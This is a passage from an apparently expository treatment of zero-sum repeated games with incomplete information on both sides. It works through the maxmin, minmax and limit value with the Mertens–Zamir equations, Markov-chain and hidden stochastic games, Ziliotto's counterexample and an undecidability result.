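Let p be the probability that k = 1 and q the probability that l = 1. In the average matrix, the top row is p − q times (1, −1, 1, −1), and the bottom row is 1 − p − q times (1, −1, −1, 1). The four columns combine the signs in all possible ways, so one of them has −|p − q| at the top and −|1 − p − q| at the bottom. No other column is cheaper for Player 2 in either row. He plays that column, Player 1 plays the row that costs her less, and

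u(p, q) = −min(|p − q|, |1 − p − q|).

This is 0 on the two diagonals of the square of priors and negative everywhere else.

With both priors equal to 1/2, we convexify first. At a given p, Player 2 can hide l, which gives −|p − 1/2|, or reveal it, which gives −min(p, 1 − p). No partial revelation is better for him than both of these, so vex u is the lower of the two values. It is largest at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4, where both values equal −1/4. Player 1 can split her prior of 1/2 into these two beliefs, so cav vex u = −1/4.

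Now suppose we concavify first. For any q, u is 0 at p = q and at p = 1 − q, whose midpoint is 1/2. Player 1 can therefore get 0 by splitting p = 1/2 into q and 1 − q. This works for every q, so Player 2 gains nothing by splitting q, and vex cav u = 0.

### Why each player wants the other to reveal first

In 1967, Aumann, Maschler and Stearns worked out what each player can guarantee in the infinitely repeated game. The maxmin is cav vex u(p, q) and the minmax is vex cav u(p, q), so the uniform value exists exactly when the two are equal. Mertens and Zamir later extended these results to a larger class of games in *Minmax and maxmin of repeated games with incomplete information*.

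To secure the maxmin, Player 1 splits p once at the start and never uses k again. After that, only Player 2's private information matters, and Player 1 is the uninformed player in a game with matrices averaged over k. She can secure vex u at the belief produced by the split, using Blackwell's method, and choosing the best split raises her guarantee to cav vex u.

The method is easy to carry out in the four-matrix game. Suppose Player 1 has moved Player 2's belief about k to 1/4. At each stage she computes the average payoff she would have so far if l were 1 and if l were 2. She plays Bottom if the average for l = 1 is lower and Top if the average for l = 2 is lower. If the belief is 3/4 instead, she swaps Top and Bottom. In a long game, both averages end up at least −1/4, apart from a small error.

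She cannot guarantee more because Player 2 can wait. Renault defines the informational content of her strategy as the expected sum of squared changes in Player 2's belief, maximized over his strategies. This sum is finite, as in the "cav u" proof. If Player 2 knows her strategy, he can begin by ignoring l and playing to draw out nearly all of this information. Once she has almost nothing left to reveal, he decides how much of l to reveal. The wait lasts a fixed number of stages, so it hardly affects the average payoff in a long enough game.

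In the four-matrix game, he then reveals l if his belief has settled between 1/4 and 3/4, and hides it otherwise. Either way, the payoff from then on is at most about −1/4.

The minmax, where Player 1 knows Player 2's strategy and replies to it, is 0. Player 2 can guarantee 0 by tossing a coin at every stage to choose between the first and second columns, because their entries cancel in every row of every matrix. Player 1 can wait until her belief about l has settled at some q, and then move his belief p about k to q or 1 − q. The top row of the average matrix contains only zeros at p = q, and the bottom row does at p = 1 − q, so she plays that row forever and gets about 0.

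The player who reveals last can choose the best reply to what the other has revealed. When both players must commit to strategies that work in every sufficiently long game, each can be made to reveal first, so the maxmin can be lower than the minmax.

The maxmin and minmax are equal if u is concave in p at every q. Then cav u = u, so the minmax is vex u. The maxmin is at least vex u and never exceeds the minmax, so it is also vex u, and Player 1's secret does not help her in the long run. Similarly, if u is convex in q at every p, the uniform value is cav u. The maxmin and minmax can also be equal at some priors and differ at others. In the four-matrix game with q = 1/2, they are equal when p is at most 1/4 or at least 3/4.

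### The limit value

Mertens and Zamir proved in 1971 that v_T(p, q) converges even when the uniform value does not exist. The limit is the only continuous function f that satisfies both

f = vex max(u, f) and f = cav min(u, f).

The vex equation describes when Player 2 has to reveal something about l. If f is below u at some pair of beliefs, he would lose more than f by hiding l while Player 1 hid k. The equation then makes f linear in q between two points where f is at least u (there may be more points if l has more than two values). Player 2 can split q into those points without changing the average of f, and at each point he loses no more than f by hiding l.

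The cav equation does the same for Player 1. Where f is above u, hiding k would give her less than f, so she splits p into beliefs at which f is at most u. Where f = u, neither player needs to reveal anything.

For the four-matrix game, the equations have an explicit solution. By symmetry it is enough to state it for p and q up to 1/2:

- f = −q(1 − 2q) if q ≤ 1/4 and p ≥ 2q(1 − q),
- f = −1/8 if q ≥ 1/4 and p ≥ 3/8,
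- f = p − 1/2 + (1/2 − q)(2√(1 − 2p) − 1) otherwise.

The top formula applies where f is at least u. It does not depend on p, as the cav equation requires when a function is the same at p and 1 − p. The bottom formula applies where f is at most u, and it is linear in q, as the vex equation requires. In the middle region f is constant, which is consistent with both equations. The formulas agree where the regions meet, and f is concave in p and convex in q.

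The following table gives the three candidate values when q = 1/2.

| p | Maxmin | Limit value | Minmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| 1/8 | −3/8 | −3/8 | −3/8 |
| 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| 3/8 | −1/4 | −1/8 | −1/8 |
| 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | 0 |

At even odds for both secrets, the limit value is −1/8, halfway between the maxmin and the minmax. Since u is 0 at those odds, Player 2 has to reveal some information about l. He moves Player 1's belief about l to 3/8 or 5/8, where u is −1/8, and both players can then stop revealing information.

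When her belief about l is 3/8, Player 1 could reveal something about k in return, moving Player 2's belief to 3/8 or 5/8, where u is 0 again. This gains her nothing, because he can then split her belief of 3/8 into 1/4 and 1/2, and u is −1/8 at both.

With one informed player, the concavification of a piecewise linear u is also piecewise linear. Here u is piecewise linear, but the formula for the limit value contains a square root. At p = q = 1/4 the limit value is (√2 − 2)/4, or about −0.146, so a solver cannot compute it exactly from a finite list of corners of u.

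### Why v_T converges

Suppose f satisfies both equations. By the minimax theorem, we can assume that Player 1 knows Player 2's strategy in the T-stage game, so she can compute the current beliefs p_t and q_t. Before each move she compares f with u at these beliefs. If f is above u, she uses the cav equation to split p_t into beliefs where f is at most u. Otherwise she leaves p_t unchanged. She then draws a row from an optimal strategy for the average matrix at the resulting beliefs.

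If Player 2's column did not depend on l, this would give her at least u, and therefore at least f, at that stage. Letting his column depend on l can lower the payoff by at most M times the expected movement of q_t, where M is again the largest absolute payoff. This is the same calculation as in the "cav u" theorem, with the players' roles exchanged.

Her splits leave the average of f unchanged. His revelations cannot lower it, because f is convex in q. The expected value of f at the current beliefs therefore never drops below f(p, q). Adding up the stages and using the bound on the total movement of q_t gives

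v_T(p, q) ≥ f(p, q) − M Σ_l √(q_l(1 − q_l)) / √T.

Player 2 has a matching reply based on the vex equation, which gives

v_T(p, q) ≤ f(p, q) + M Σ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) / √T.

So v_T converges to f with an error of order 1/√T. Since v_T can have only one limit, the equations have at most one solution. Proving that a solution always exists takes a separate argument. For discounted games, the same reasoning gives an error of order √λ. Renault's survey gives order λ, which is too small because Zamir's game has an error of order √λ even with only one informed player.

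In the four-matrix game at even odds, both bounds are 1/√T, so v_T is within 1/√T of −1/8. The one- and two-stage games can be solved by hand. In the one-stage game, Player 2 plays the first column if l = 1 and the second if l = 2. Player 1 then loses 1/2 on average whichever row she plays, so v_1 = −1/2. If Player 2 plays this way at the first stage of the two-stage game, he reveals l to Player 1, and the second-stage payoff is 0. He cannot do better by waiting until the second stage to use l, so v_2 = −1/4.

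In *An Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, Rosenberg and Sorin reach the limit without constructing replies stage by stage. They start from the recursive formula that links the value of a game to the value of what remains after one stage, and let the weight of that stage shrink to 0. At weight 0, the stage payoffs drop out and the formula requires only that the players can maintain some level of future payoff, which many functions satisfy. The rate at which the formula's result changes as the weight rises from 0 depends on the stage payoffs, and this rate determines f. The proof covers both v_T and the discounted value v_λ, and they show that their conditions are equivalent to Mertens and Zamir's equations.

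### Solving the equations by iteration

For most games the solution has no explicit formula, but a solver can trap it between two sequences of functions. Start the lower sequence with the maxmin and the upper one with the minmax:

L_1 = cav vex u, and L_{n+1} = cav vex max(u, L_n),

U_1 = vex cav u, and U_{n+1} = vex cav min(u, U_n).

Each L_n lies at or below f. If L_n ≤ f, then max(u, L_n) ≤ max(u, f), and convexifying the right-hand side gives f. Concavifying afterwards keeps the result at or below f, because f is concave in p. Similarly, each U_n lies at or above f.

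The lower sequence rises to a limit L that satisfies the vex equation. Player 2's half of the convergence proof uses only that equation and concavity in p, so it also applies to L and shows that v_T cannot exceed L in the long run. Therefore L is at least f. Since L is also at most f, the two are equal. The corresponding argument for Player 1 shows that the upper sequence falls to f.

L_1 is what Player 1 gets if she reveals once and Player 2 answers once. L_2 is what she gets if, after his answer, she can either hide k for good and take u, or start another exchange worth L_1.

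We can compute L_2 in the four-matrix game at even odds for p between 1/4 and 1/2. In this range, L_1 is −min(q, 1/4) for q up to 1/2. As q increases from 0, the function max(u, L_1) falls from 0 to −p/2 at q = p/2, rises back to 0 at q = p, and falls to p − 1/2 at q = 1/2. Starting from q = 1/2, Player 2 can split Player 1's belief into p/2 and 1 − p/2, which gives −p/2, or reveal nothing, which gives p − 1/2, and he chooses the option with the lower value.

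Player 1 therefore wants the p that maximizes the lower of the two numbers. This is p = 1/3, where both equal −1/6. She splits her prior of 1/2 into 1/3 and 2/3, which gives L_2 = −1/6. In the first round she had to stop at 1/4 and 3/4, because Player 2 could reveal l completely without facing a reply.

| Round | Lower bound at even odds | Upper bound at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.250 | 0 |
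| 2 | −0.167 | −0.086 |
| 3 | −0.150 | −0.101 |
| Limit | −0.125 | −0.125 |

When each secret has two possible values, a solver can store the functions on a square grid of priors and compute one-dimensional envelopes along its lines. It can stop when the two bounds are close enough, allowing for the error from the grid.

### Games of a fixed length

For a short game, the solver can use a recursion on both beliefs. Let x_k be Player 1's row probabilities at the first stage if her secret is k, and y_l Player 2's column probabilities if his is l. Write g(x, y) for the expected payoff of that stage, x̄(i) and ȳ(j) for the overall probabilities of row i and column j, and p_i and q_j for the beliefs after them. Then

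(T + 1) v_{T+1}(p, q) = val [g(x, y) + T Σ_i Σ_j x̄(i) ȳ(j) v_T(p_i, q_j)],

where val now means the value of the game in which Player 1 chooses x and Player 2 chooses y.

Rosenberg and Sorin point out that neither player could compute both p_i and q_j during play, but that the value would be the same if a referee announced both after every stage. To compute only the value, a solver can therefore treat the pair of beliefs as the visible state of a stochastic game.

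Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton note that Player 1 can no longer build a strategy from the recursion, and neither can Player 2, because each player's update now requires the other's strategy. Bernard De Meyer and Alexandre Marino used the dual game to solve this problem for independent secrets. Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton extend the method to correlated secrets, where the recursion for the dual game needs an additional variable to track weights. An earlier construction by Heuer gives strategies that become optimal only as the game gets longer.

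The game is simpler if Player 2 sees each row before he chooses his column. Ponssard and Sorin, in *Some Results on Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information*, prove that v_T then rises with T and stays within C/T of its limit for some constant C. The order 1/T is the best possible. The limit solves the same pair of equations, with u computed for the game in which Player 1 moves first. The four-matrix game still has limit value −1/8, because at every pair of beliefs one column of the average matrix is best for Player 2 against both rows.

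### When the secrets are correlated

So far we have assumed that k and l are independent, but in practice they are often dependent. For example, two bidders who have each surveyed the same oil field will tend to have similar results. Let π(k, l) be the joint probability of the two secrets.

Player 1's moves depend on k but not on l, so observing them multiplies the probabilities of all pairs (k, l) with the same k by a common factor and leaves the probability of l given k unchanged. Suppose that π assigns probability 3/8 to each of the two pairs in which the secrets match and 1/8 to each of the two in which they differ. Player 1 then cannot change the belief about k of an observer who knows neither secret without also changing the observer's belief about l. For example, if Player 1 reveals that k = 1, the observer raises the probability that l = 1 from 1/2 to 3/4.

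The remedy is to restrict each operation to certain directions. From a given π, Player 1 can reach only the distributions α_k π(k, l), where the factors α_k are nonnegative and make the total 1. The concavification of u is now the smallest function above u that is concave along every such set. Player 2 can reach only distributions of the form β_l π(k, l), and convexification applies along those. Renault reports that, with these definitions, the formulas for the maxmin and the minmax, the convergence of v_T and the two equations for the limit all still hold.

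Ponssard and Sorin also give a linear program for finite games with correlated secrets. For a single stage it is to

maximise Σ_l z_l, subject to z_l ≤ Σ_k π(k, l) Σ_i x_k(i) G_kl(i,j) for every l and every column j,

where each x_k is a probability distribution over rows. Here z_l is the part of the payoff that Player 1 secures from the cases in which Player 2's secret is l. A longer game fits the same program if the "rows" and "columns" are complete plans.

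They illustrate their results with a three-state example. Player 1 learns only whether the state is 1, and Player 2 learns only whether it is 3. The matrix is [0 0; 1 −1] in states 1 and 3, and [0 0; 1 2] in state 2. Suppose the states are equally likely and Player 1 plays Bottom with probability x in state 1 and y in the other two. In state 3, Player 2 knows the state and plays Right, which contributes −y/3 to the expected payoff. In states 1 and 2, which he cannot tell apart, Left contributes (x + y)/3 and Right contributes (2y − x)/3, and he picks the smaller.

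The total is min(x, y − x)/3. Player 1 maximizes it by setting y = 1 and x = 1/2, so the value is 1/6. She plays Bottom in state 3, where it loses, because she cannot tell that state from state 2, where it wins.

### Knowing the state but not the opponent's prior

The players' secrets are also correlated in Sorin and Zamir's *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides*. Player 1 knows the payoff matrix but not Player 2's prior, which is in effect Player 2's secret.

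The matrices [0 0; 5 −3] in state 1 and [0 0; −3 5] in state 2 illustrate the effect. If state 1 has probability p, Bottom pays 8p − 3 against Left and 5 − 8p against Right, while Top always pays 0. The non-revealing value u(p) is therefore positive only for p between 3/8 and 5/8, and its maximum is 1, at p = 1/2.

Chance tosses a fair coin. After heads, it picks state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and after tails, it always picks state 1. Player 2 sees the coin but not the state, so his prior for state 1 is 1/2 after heads and 1 after tails. Player 1 sees the state but not the coin. This procedure is common knowledge.

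If Player 1 also saw the coin, the "cav u" theorem would apply. She would get 1 after heads and 0 after tails, an average of 1/2. When she does not see the coin, the minmax is also 1/2 by Sorin and Zamir's formula, but the maxmin is 0.

Player 1 can guarantee 0 by always playing Top. To see why she cannot guarantee more, suppose Player 2 waits until she has revealed all she will reveal about the state. State 1 has probability 3/4, so for someone who has not seen the coin, the odds in its favour start at 3 to 1. If those odds are still 5 to 3 or higher after her signals, Player 2 plays Right whatever the coin showed, and his expected loss is at most 0.

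If her signals bring the odds below 5 to 3, they have multiplied those odds by less than 5/9. They multiply Player 2's own odds after heads by the same factor, which takes his odds from even to below 5 to 9. His probability for state 1 is then below 5/14, which is less than 3/8, so he loses nothing on average by playing Left. After tails he knows that the state is 1, and he loses nothing by playing Right.

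Each signal Player 1 sends affects both of Player 2's possible beliefs, and no signal moves both to where she wants them. Sorin and Zamir give an example in which the limit value lies strictly between the maxmin and the minmax at some priors.

### Which number is the value?

By Mertens and Zamir's theorem, the limit value always exists and approximates the value of every sufficiently long game of known length and of every discounted game with sufficiently patient players. The lack of a uniform value can therefore be seen as a defect of the infinitely repeated game, which nobody actually plays. Players who know that there will be 10,000 stages have a well-defined problem, and in the four-matrix game at even odds, the value is within 0.01 of −1/8.

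Neyman and Sorin (2009), in *Repeated games with public uncertain duration process*, study games in which the players do not know the number of stages and may learn about it during play, but always share the same information about it. As the expected number of stages grows, the value per expected stage converges to the same limit as v_T.

Where the maxmin is below the limit value, Player 1 has no single strategy that secures the limit value in every sufficiently long game. How fast she should reveal k depends on how much of the game is left, so a plan designed for 10,000 stages may reveal too much too early in a game of a million stages. If she uses the same plan for every length, Player 2 can wait.

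This becomes a practical problem when one player knows more about the length than the other. Neyman (2012), in *The Value of Two-Person Zero-Sum Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, proves that every number between the maxmin and the minmax is the value of some long finite game in which the players have different information about the number of stages. In the four-matrix game at even odds, changing what each player knows about the length can therefore produce any value from −1/4 to 0, even with the same matrices and priors.

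Neyman's result weakens the argument that the gap exists only because play is infinite. The limit value is the right forecast when the players know the length of the game or are equally unsure of it. If the opponent may know more about when play will end, Player 1 can rely only on the maxmin and Player 2 only on the minmax.

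## When the state changes during play

In some games, the state follows a Markov chain that Player 1 observes, while Player 2 knows only its probabilities. Both players still see each other's moves but not the payoffs. *The value of Markov chain games with lack of information* (Renault, 2006) proves that every such game with finitely many states and moves has a uniform value. But Renault's formula for the value is hard to use, and he could not compute it even for a version of Game B in which the state changes.

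Player 2's belief now moves in two steps. Player 1's row shifts it by Bayes' rule, as before, and then the chain shifts it again. If there are two states and the state stays the same with probability a after each stage, a belief q in state 1 turns into

m(q) = 1 − a + (2a − 1)q.

When a is at least 1/2, this multiplies the belief's distance from 1/2 by 2a − 1. At a = 0.9, a belief of 0.75 drops to 0.7, and if Player 1 ignores the state for 20 stages, Player 2's belief ends up within 0.006 of 1/2, wherever it started.

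### Using information without giving it away

When the state changes during play, Player 1 can sometimes use her knowledge without revealing anything that helps Player 2 for the rest of the game, which is impossible with a fixed state and visible moves. At a = 1/2 the chain has no memory, so anything Player 2 learns about the current state is useless one stage later, and Player 1 repeats her best one-stage plan at every stage. The long-run values of Games A, B and C are then 0, 1/2 and 2, the same as when the state is fixed and Player 2 sees nothing.

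Renault extends this to any chain that can reach every state from every other and has no fixed cycle. Such a chain has a single stationary distribution p*, and Player 2's belief returns to it whenever Player 1 stops using the state. Player 1 can play an optimal strategy for the T-stage game with prior p*, ignore the state briefly until the belief is back near p*, and start again. Player 2 can use the same block strategy as with a fixed state. With long blocks, each player can guarantee nearly the limit of v_T(p*), so that limit is the uniform value for every initial prior.

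In Game C, Player 1 must renew her lottery as the state changes. With a fixed state, she moved Player 2's belief to 3/4 or 1/4 once and then repeated the same row. At a = 0.9, the belief of 3/4 after Top falls to 0.7 before the next stage. She can return it to 3/4 with probability 0.9, or move it to 1/4 with probability 0.1, by playing Top again with probability 27/28 if the state is now 1 and 3/4 if it is now 2. This secures at least 1 at every stage, and the same method works for every a from 1/2 to 1.

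In the general case, some information about the state stays useful and some soon goes out of date. In one of Renault's examples, states 1 and 2 change into each other with probability 1/3 at each stage and state 3 never changes, so it always matters whether the state is 3, but it soon stops mattering whether the state is currently 1 or 2. Renault calls a plan non-revealing if it never changes Player 2's forecast of the distant future, though it may reveal a good deal about the current state.

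Let w(p) be the value of the infinite game in which Player 1 may use only non-revealing plans. The uniform value is the concavification of w, evaluated at the long-run forecast from the prior. In the three-state example, a prior of (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) gives the forecast (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). For a chain that alternates in a fixed cycle, the forecast must also include the position in the cycle.

If the state never changes, w is the u of the "cav u" theorem, and a solver can find it by linear programming. For a chain with a single stationary distribution and no cycle, every plan is non-revealing. Computing w is then the same problem as computing the value of the original game, so the formula doesn't simplify the computation. Renault's proof also gives Player 2 an optimal strategy but doesn't settle whether Player 1 has one. Gensbittel and Renault (2018), in *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete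 information on both sides*, report that Neyman later proved that Player 1 does.

### Game B with a moving state

Renault's example is Game B with a state that persists with probability a. According to Gensbittel and Renault, it was very difficult to solve except for particular transition probabilities, for which Johannes Hörner and colleagues solved it. We only need to consider a from 1/2 to 1, because replacing a with 1 − a mirrors each new belief and leaves the value unchanged.

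As with a fixed state, Player 1 can keep the two columns level. The stage payoff is then b, the probability that the state is 1 and she plays Top, and the total value satisfies

V_{T+1}(p) = max_b [b + (1 − p) V_T(m(b/(1 − p))) + p V_T(m(b/p))].

For large T, V_T(p) should be close to Tv + h(p), where v is the long-run value and h measures the advantage of starting at p. Try h(p) = s min(p, 1 − p) with s = 1/(4a − 1). Raising b by a small amount costs at most 2(2a − 1)s times that amount later. This is less than the immediate gain, so Player 1 takes the largest possible b. For p up to 1/2 this is p. If m(p/(1 − p)) is at least 1/2, the bracket with h in place of V_T becomes

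p + s[a − (3a − 1)p] + s(1 − a)p = sa + sp.

The guess therefore works with v = sa, that is,

v = a/(4a − 1).

The condition on m requires p ≥ 1/3. After the first stage, the belief always lies between 1 − a and a, so the condition holds if a is at most 2/3. The value falls from 1/2 at a = 1/2 to 2/5 at a = 2/3. For larger a, the calculation overstates what Player 1 gets from some beliefs, so a/(4a − 1) is only an upper bound.

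The strategy behind this formula is greedy. In the state that Player 2 thinks less likely, Player 1 always plays the row with the 1 in it. If that state has probability p, she plays the good row of the other state with probability p/(1 − p), and otherwise the same row as in the less likely state. The payoff is p, which is also the probability that her row gives the state away. Her average payoff is therefore the frequency of giveaways, or one divided by the mean number of stages between them:

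v = 1 / [1 + (1 − p_0) + (1 − p_0)(1 − p_1) + …].

Here p_0 = 1 − a, and each p_{n+1} is the smaller of m(p_n/(1 − p_n)) and 1 − m(p_n/(1 − p_n)). At a = 0.7, the giveaways are 2.63 stages apart on average, and the value is 0.380. The greedy strategy remains optimal and the series remains correct for a up to about 0.719.

At a = 0.9 the greedy strategy earns only 0.248, slightly less than the 1/4 Player 1 can get by flipping a coin. She needs to reveal less at each stage, and a quadratic guess shows how much less. With K = 1/(4(1 − a)(2a − 1)), replacing V_T by K p(1 − p) in the recursion and dropping the limit on b makes the best b equal to p(1 − p)/(2a − 1). The maximum is then exactly

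a/(8a − 4) + K p(1 − p).

By induction, V_T(p) is at most T a/(8a − 4) + K p(1 − p), so the long-run value is at most a/(8a − 4). This bound is tighter than the other upper bound when a is above 3/4. At a = 0.9, it equals 0.28125.

Player 1 can almost reach this bound. With the b just found, Player 2's belief at the next stage is 0.1 higher after Top and 0.1 lower after Bottom. Top has probability 1 − p, so the belief tends to return towards the middle. The plan is feasible for beliefs from 0.2 to 0.8. At 0.9, Player 1 can first split the belief into 0.8 and 1 with equal probability, and at 0.1 she can split it into 0 and 0.2 in the same way. Starting from even odds, the long-run frequencies are as follows.

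| Belief in state 1 | Share of stages | Stage payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.7% | 0.3125 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 41.2% | 0.3 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 23.5% | 0.2625 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 7.1% | 0.2 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 3.5% | 0.1 |

The average is 0.2801, so the value at a = 0.9 is 0.28 to two decimal places. The next table combines these results. At a = 0.8, the lower bound comes from the greedy strategy.

| Probability a that the state persists | Long-run value of Game B |
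|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | 0.429 |
| 2/3 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.380 |
| 0.8 | 0.322 to 0.334 |
| 0.9 | 0.280 to 0.282 |
| 1 (even odds) | 1/4 |

### Patience and short stages

The 2025 paper *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* shows that if the prior is a stationary distribution of the chain, the discounted value v_λ never rises as λ falls, so Player 1 cannot gain when the players become more patient. The paper's proof is for a model of persuasion and adds a chance event that erases the receiver's memory. In a zero-sum game, there is a short argument because Player 2 can erase his own memory.

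Suppose λ = 0.01 and Player 2 has an optimal strategy for λ = 0.02. After each stage, he restarts that strategy with probability 1/99. Multiplying the probability of no restart, 98/99, by the discount factor, 0.99, gives 0.98, so the stages between restarts are weighted as in the game with λ = 0.02. The restarts do not depend on the state, so the state again has its stationary distribution p* at each restart. Player 1 therefore averages at most v_0.02(p*) between restarts, so v_0.01(p*) is at most v_0.02(p*).

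From other priors, patience can help her. In the memoryless Game B,

v_λ(p) = λ min(p, 1 − p) + (1 − λ)/2.

At p = 1/2 this is 1/2 for every λ. At p = 0, where Player 2 starts out knowing the state, it rises from 0 to 1/2 as λ falls from 1 to 0.

The 2025 paper also proves that, for chains with one stationary distribution and no cycle, the gap between v_λ and its limit shrinks faster than λ^α for every α below 1. The general bound for a fixed state is of order √λ. Ignoring constants, these bounds guarantee an error of at most 0.01 at λ = 0.0001 when the state is fixed, and at a λ not far below 0.01 when it follows such a chain.

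If the players meet more often while the state changes at the same pace, each stage gets shorter and a approaches 1. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) gives an algorithm for the limit of very short stages with two states. It divides the beliefs into intervals. In some, Player 1 reveals nothing and lets the belief drift towards p*. She avoids the others by splitting the belief between their endpoints. If the belief would drift from an endpoint into an interval she avoids, she holds it at that endpoint by revealing a little at a time, until it jumps to the other end. In Game C with equal switching rates, the interval to avoid runs from 1/4 to 3/4, and she secures 1 throughout.

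In Game B she reveals nothing, because u is concave, and her payoff is the discounted average of u along the drifting belief. If each state turns into the other at rate π, the distance from 1/2 shrinks at rate 2π. Integrating gives the formula that Novikov (2024), in *Asymptotic Value in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration*, quotes from earlier work by Pierre Cardaliaguet and colleagues:

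v_λ(p) = 1/4 − (2p − 1)²/4 × λ/(λ + 4π).

As the players become more patient, this value tends to 1/4, which is the value when the state is fixed and both states are equally likely. Player 1 gains no lasting advantage here when the state changes in continuous time, but she gets 1/2 if it is redrawn between stages.

### Two private chains and controlled transitions

Gensbittel and Renault let each player watch one of two independent chains. They prove that v_T always converges. Once temporary states and cycles are removed, the limit solves the Mertens–Zamir equations with u replaced by the limit value of the game in which neither player changes the other's forecast of the distant future.

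If both chains can get from every state to every other and are aperiodic, the uniform value exists too, and the proof uses the same block strategies as with one chain. With fixed secrets it may not exist, because each player can wait for the other to reveal first. When the secrets keep changing, waiting gains nothing. In the four-matrix game with fixed secrets at even odds, the maxmin, limit value and minmax are −1/4, −1/8 and 0. If chance redraws both secrets after every stage, the players repeat the one-stage game, and all three become −1/2. Player 2 gains more than Player 1 from this change because he can now use l at every stage without hurting his later payoffs.

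The chains so far change state independently of the players' moves. If the moves affect the transitions, Player 1 may want to steer the state as well as hide it, and Player 2 may be able to trap her in a bad state. Renault notes that some of these games have no uniform value. Dinah Rosenberg and colleagues proved existence for one class, in which one of several stochastic games is chosen at random, only Player 1 learns which, and only one player controls the transitions. In general, even the limit value can fail to exist when one player sees the state and the other receives no signals about it.

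### A moving state that neither player sees

In a hidden stochastic game, the state changes and both players see only each other's moves and a shared signal. In *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, Renault and Ziliotto (2018) give the example of firms that extract the same exhaustible resource without knowing how much is left.

As in shared learning about a fixed state, the players' common belief serves as the visible state of a stochastic game, but the update now includes the transitions. Suppose the belief is p, the players play i and j, and they see signal s. Let q(k′, s | k, i, j) be the probability of that signal and of new state k′ when the current state is k. The next belief is

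p′(k′) = Σ_k p(k) q(k′, s | k, i, j) / Σ_k Σ_l p(k) q(l, s | k, i, j).

The stage payoffs at belief p are those of the average game. For any T or λ, a solver can work backwards or iterate on functions of the belief, as in earlier sections.

The value is harder to analyze in the long run. Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that a stochastic game with finitely many visible states has a uniform value. Their result doesn't directly cover hidden states, because beliefs then take the place of states, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs. If the state is fixed, the total change in a shared belief is limited, but a changing state can keep the belief changing forever.

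### Ziliotto's counterexample

*Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (Ziliotto, 2016) gives a hidden stochastic game with seven states, two moves and two signals in which v_λ has no limit. The game has two sides, and Player 1 receives 1 per stage on one side and 0 on the other. Only Player 2 can end a stay on the 1-side, and only Player 1 can end a stay on the 0-side. Each player can wait or quit.

On the 0-side, the hidden state is either safe or dangerous. If Player 1 quits in the safe state, play moves to the 1-side. If she quits in the dangerous state, the payoff is 0 for ever. She always arrives in the dangerous state, so quitting at once would fix the payoff at 0. Each time she waits, the players see a good or a bad signal with equal probability. A good signal halves the probability of danger, and a bad one resets it to 1. After n good signals in a row, quitting fixes the payoff at 0 with probability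 2^(−n).

Waiting for n good signals in a row takes 2^(n+1) − 2 stages on average, the same as waiting for n heads in a row. Let r = 2^(−n) be the risk. The wait uses up roughly 2λ/r of the discounted weight, so one visit to the 0-side costs Player 1 about

r + 2λ/r.

This is smallest at r = √(2λ), where both terms are equal. More patient players wait longer and take smaller risks.

Player 2 faces the same problem on the 1-side, except that an extra hidden state there makes his risk fall only after every second good signal, by a factor of four each time. His possible risks are therefore 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, while Player 1 can also choose 1/2, 1/8 and so on.

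If c_1 and c_2 are the two players' costs per visit, the value is close to c_2/(c_1 + c_2), because the weights on payoffs 1 and 0 are in the ratio c_2 to c_1. When √(2λ) is an even power of 1/2, both players can choose the ideal risk, so their costs are equal and the value tends to 1/2. When √(2λ) is an odd power of 1/2, Player 2 has to take twice or half the ideal risk. His cost is then (2 + 1/2)√(2λ) = 2.5√(2λ), compared with 2√(2λ) for Player 1, and the value tends to 2.5/4.5 = 5/9.

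The exact formula gives these values when play begins in the dangerous state on the 1-side.

| λ | Good signals before Player 1 quits | Good signals before Player 2 quits | v_λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−13) | 6 | 6 | 0.508 |
| 2^(−15) | 7 | 8 | 0.559 |
| 2^(−17) | 8 | 8 | 0.502 |
| 2^(−19) | 9 | 10 | 0.556 |

The oscillation never dies out. Player 2's handicap hurts him about as much however patient the players are, because the ideal risk keeps falling between two risks available to him.

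The example refuted two conjectures Mertens made in 1986. The first was that v_T and v_λ converge to the same limit in every finite zero-sum repeated game. The second was that this limit is also the maxmin if Player 1 always knows at least as much as Player 2. Ziliotto's game meets this condition because the players have the same information.

The players see their payoffs, and only one of them has a real choice at any stage, so complicated reasoning about each other's beliefs does not cause the failure. To make v_T diverge as well, Ziliotto spaced the risks further apart. If Player 1's risk falls only after every r-th good signal and Player 2's after every 2r-th, v_λ comes close to both 1/2 and (2^r + 2^(−r))/(2^r + 2^(−r) + 2), which is 0.94 at r = 5. For large enough r, the value changes so slowly with λ that v_T oscillates in the same way. Ziliotto also adapted the construction to a game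 without any signals about the state.

### No algorithm for the general case

Even when a long-run value exists, computing it may be impossible. *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2003 theorem of Omid Madani and colleagues about a single decision-maker who receives no signals. The uniform value always exists in this case, but no algorithm can decide for all such problems whether it is above or below a given number x, even if either answer counts as correct when the value is within ε of x.

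A decision-maker without signals only has to choose a sequence of moves, so the difficulty is not strategic. She can get as close to the value as she likes using plans with finite memory, and the average payoff of each such plan is computable. A program could try longer and longer plans, and its best result would rise towards the value. But no general rule can determine when to stop, since some much longer plan might do far better. A rule that always worked would give the algorithm that the theorem rules out.

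The result also holds for two-player hidden stochastic games, since these include games in which the second player has no influence. It does not apply to games with a fixed number of stages, which a computer can always solve given enough time.

### When beliefs forget where they started

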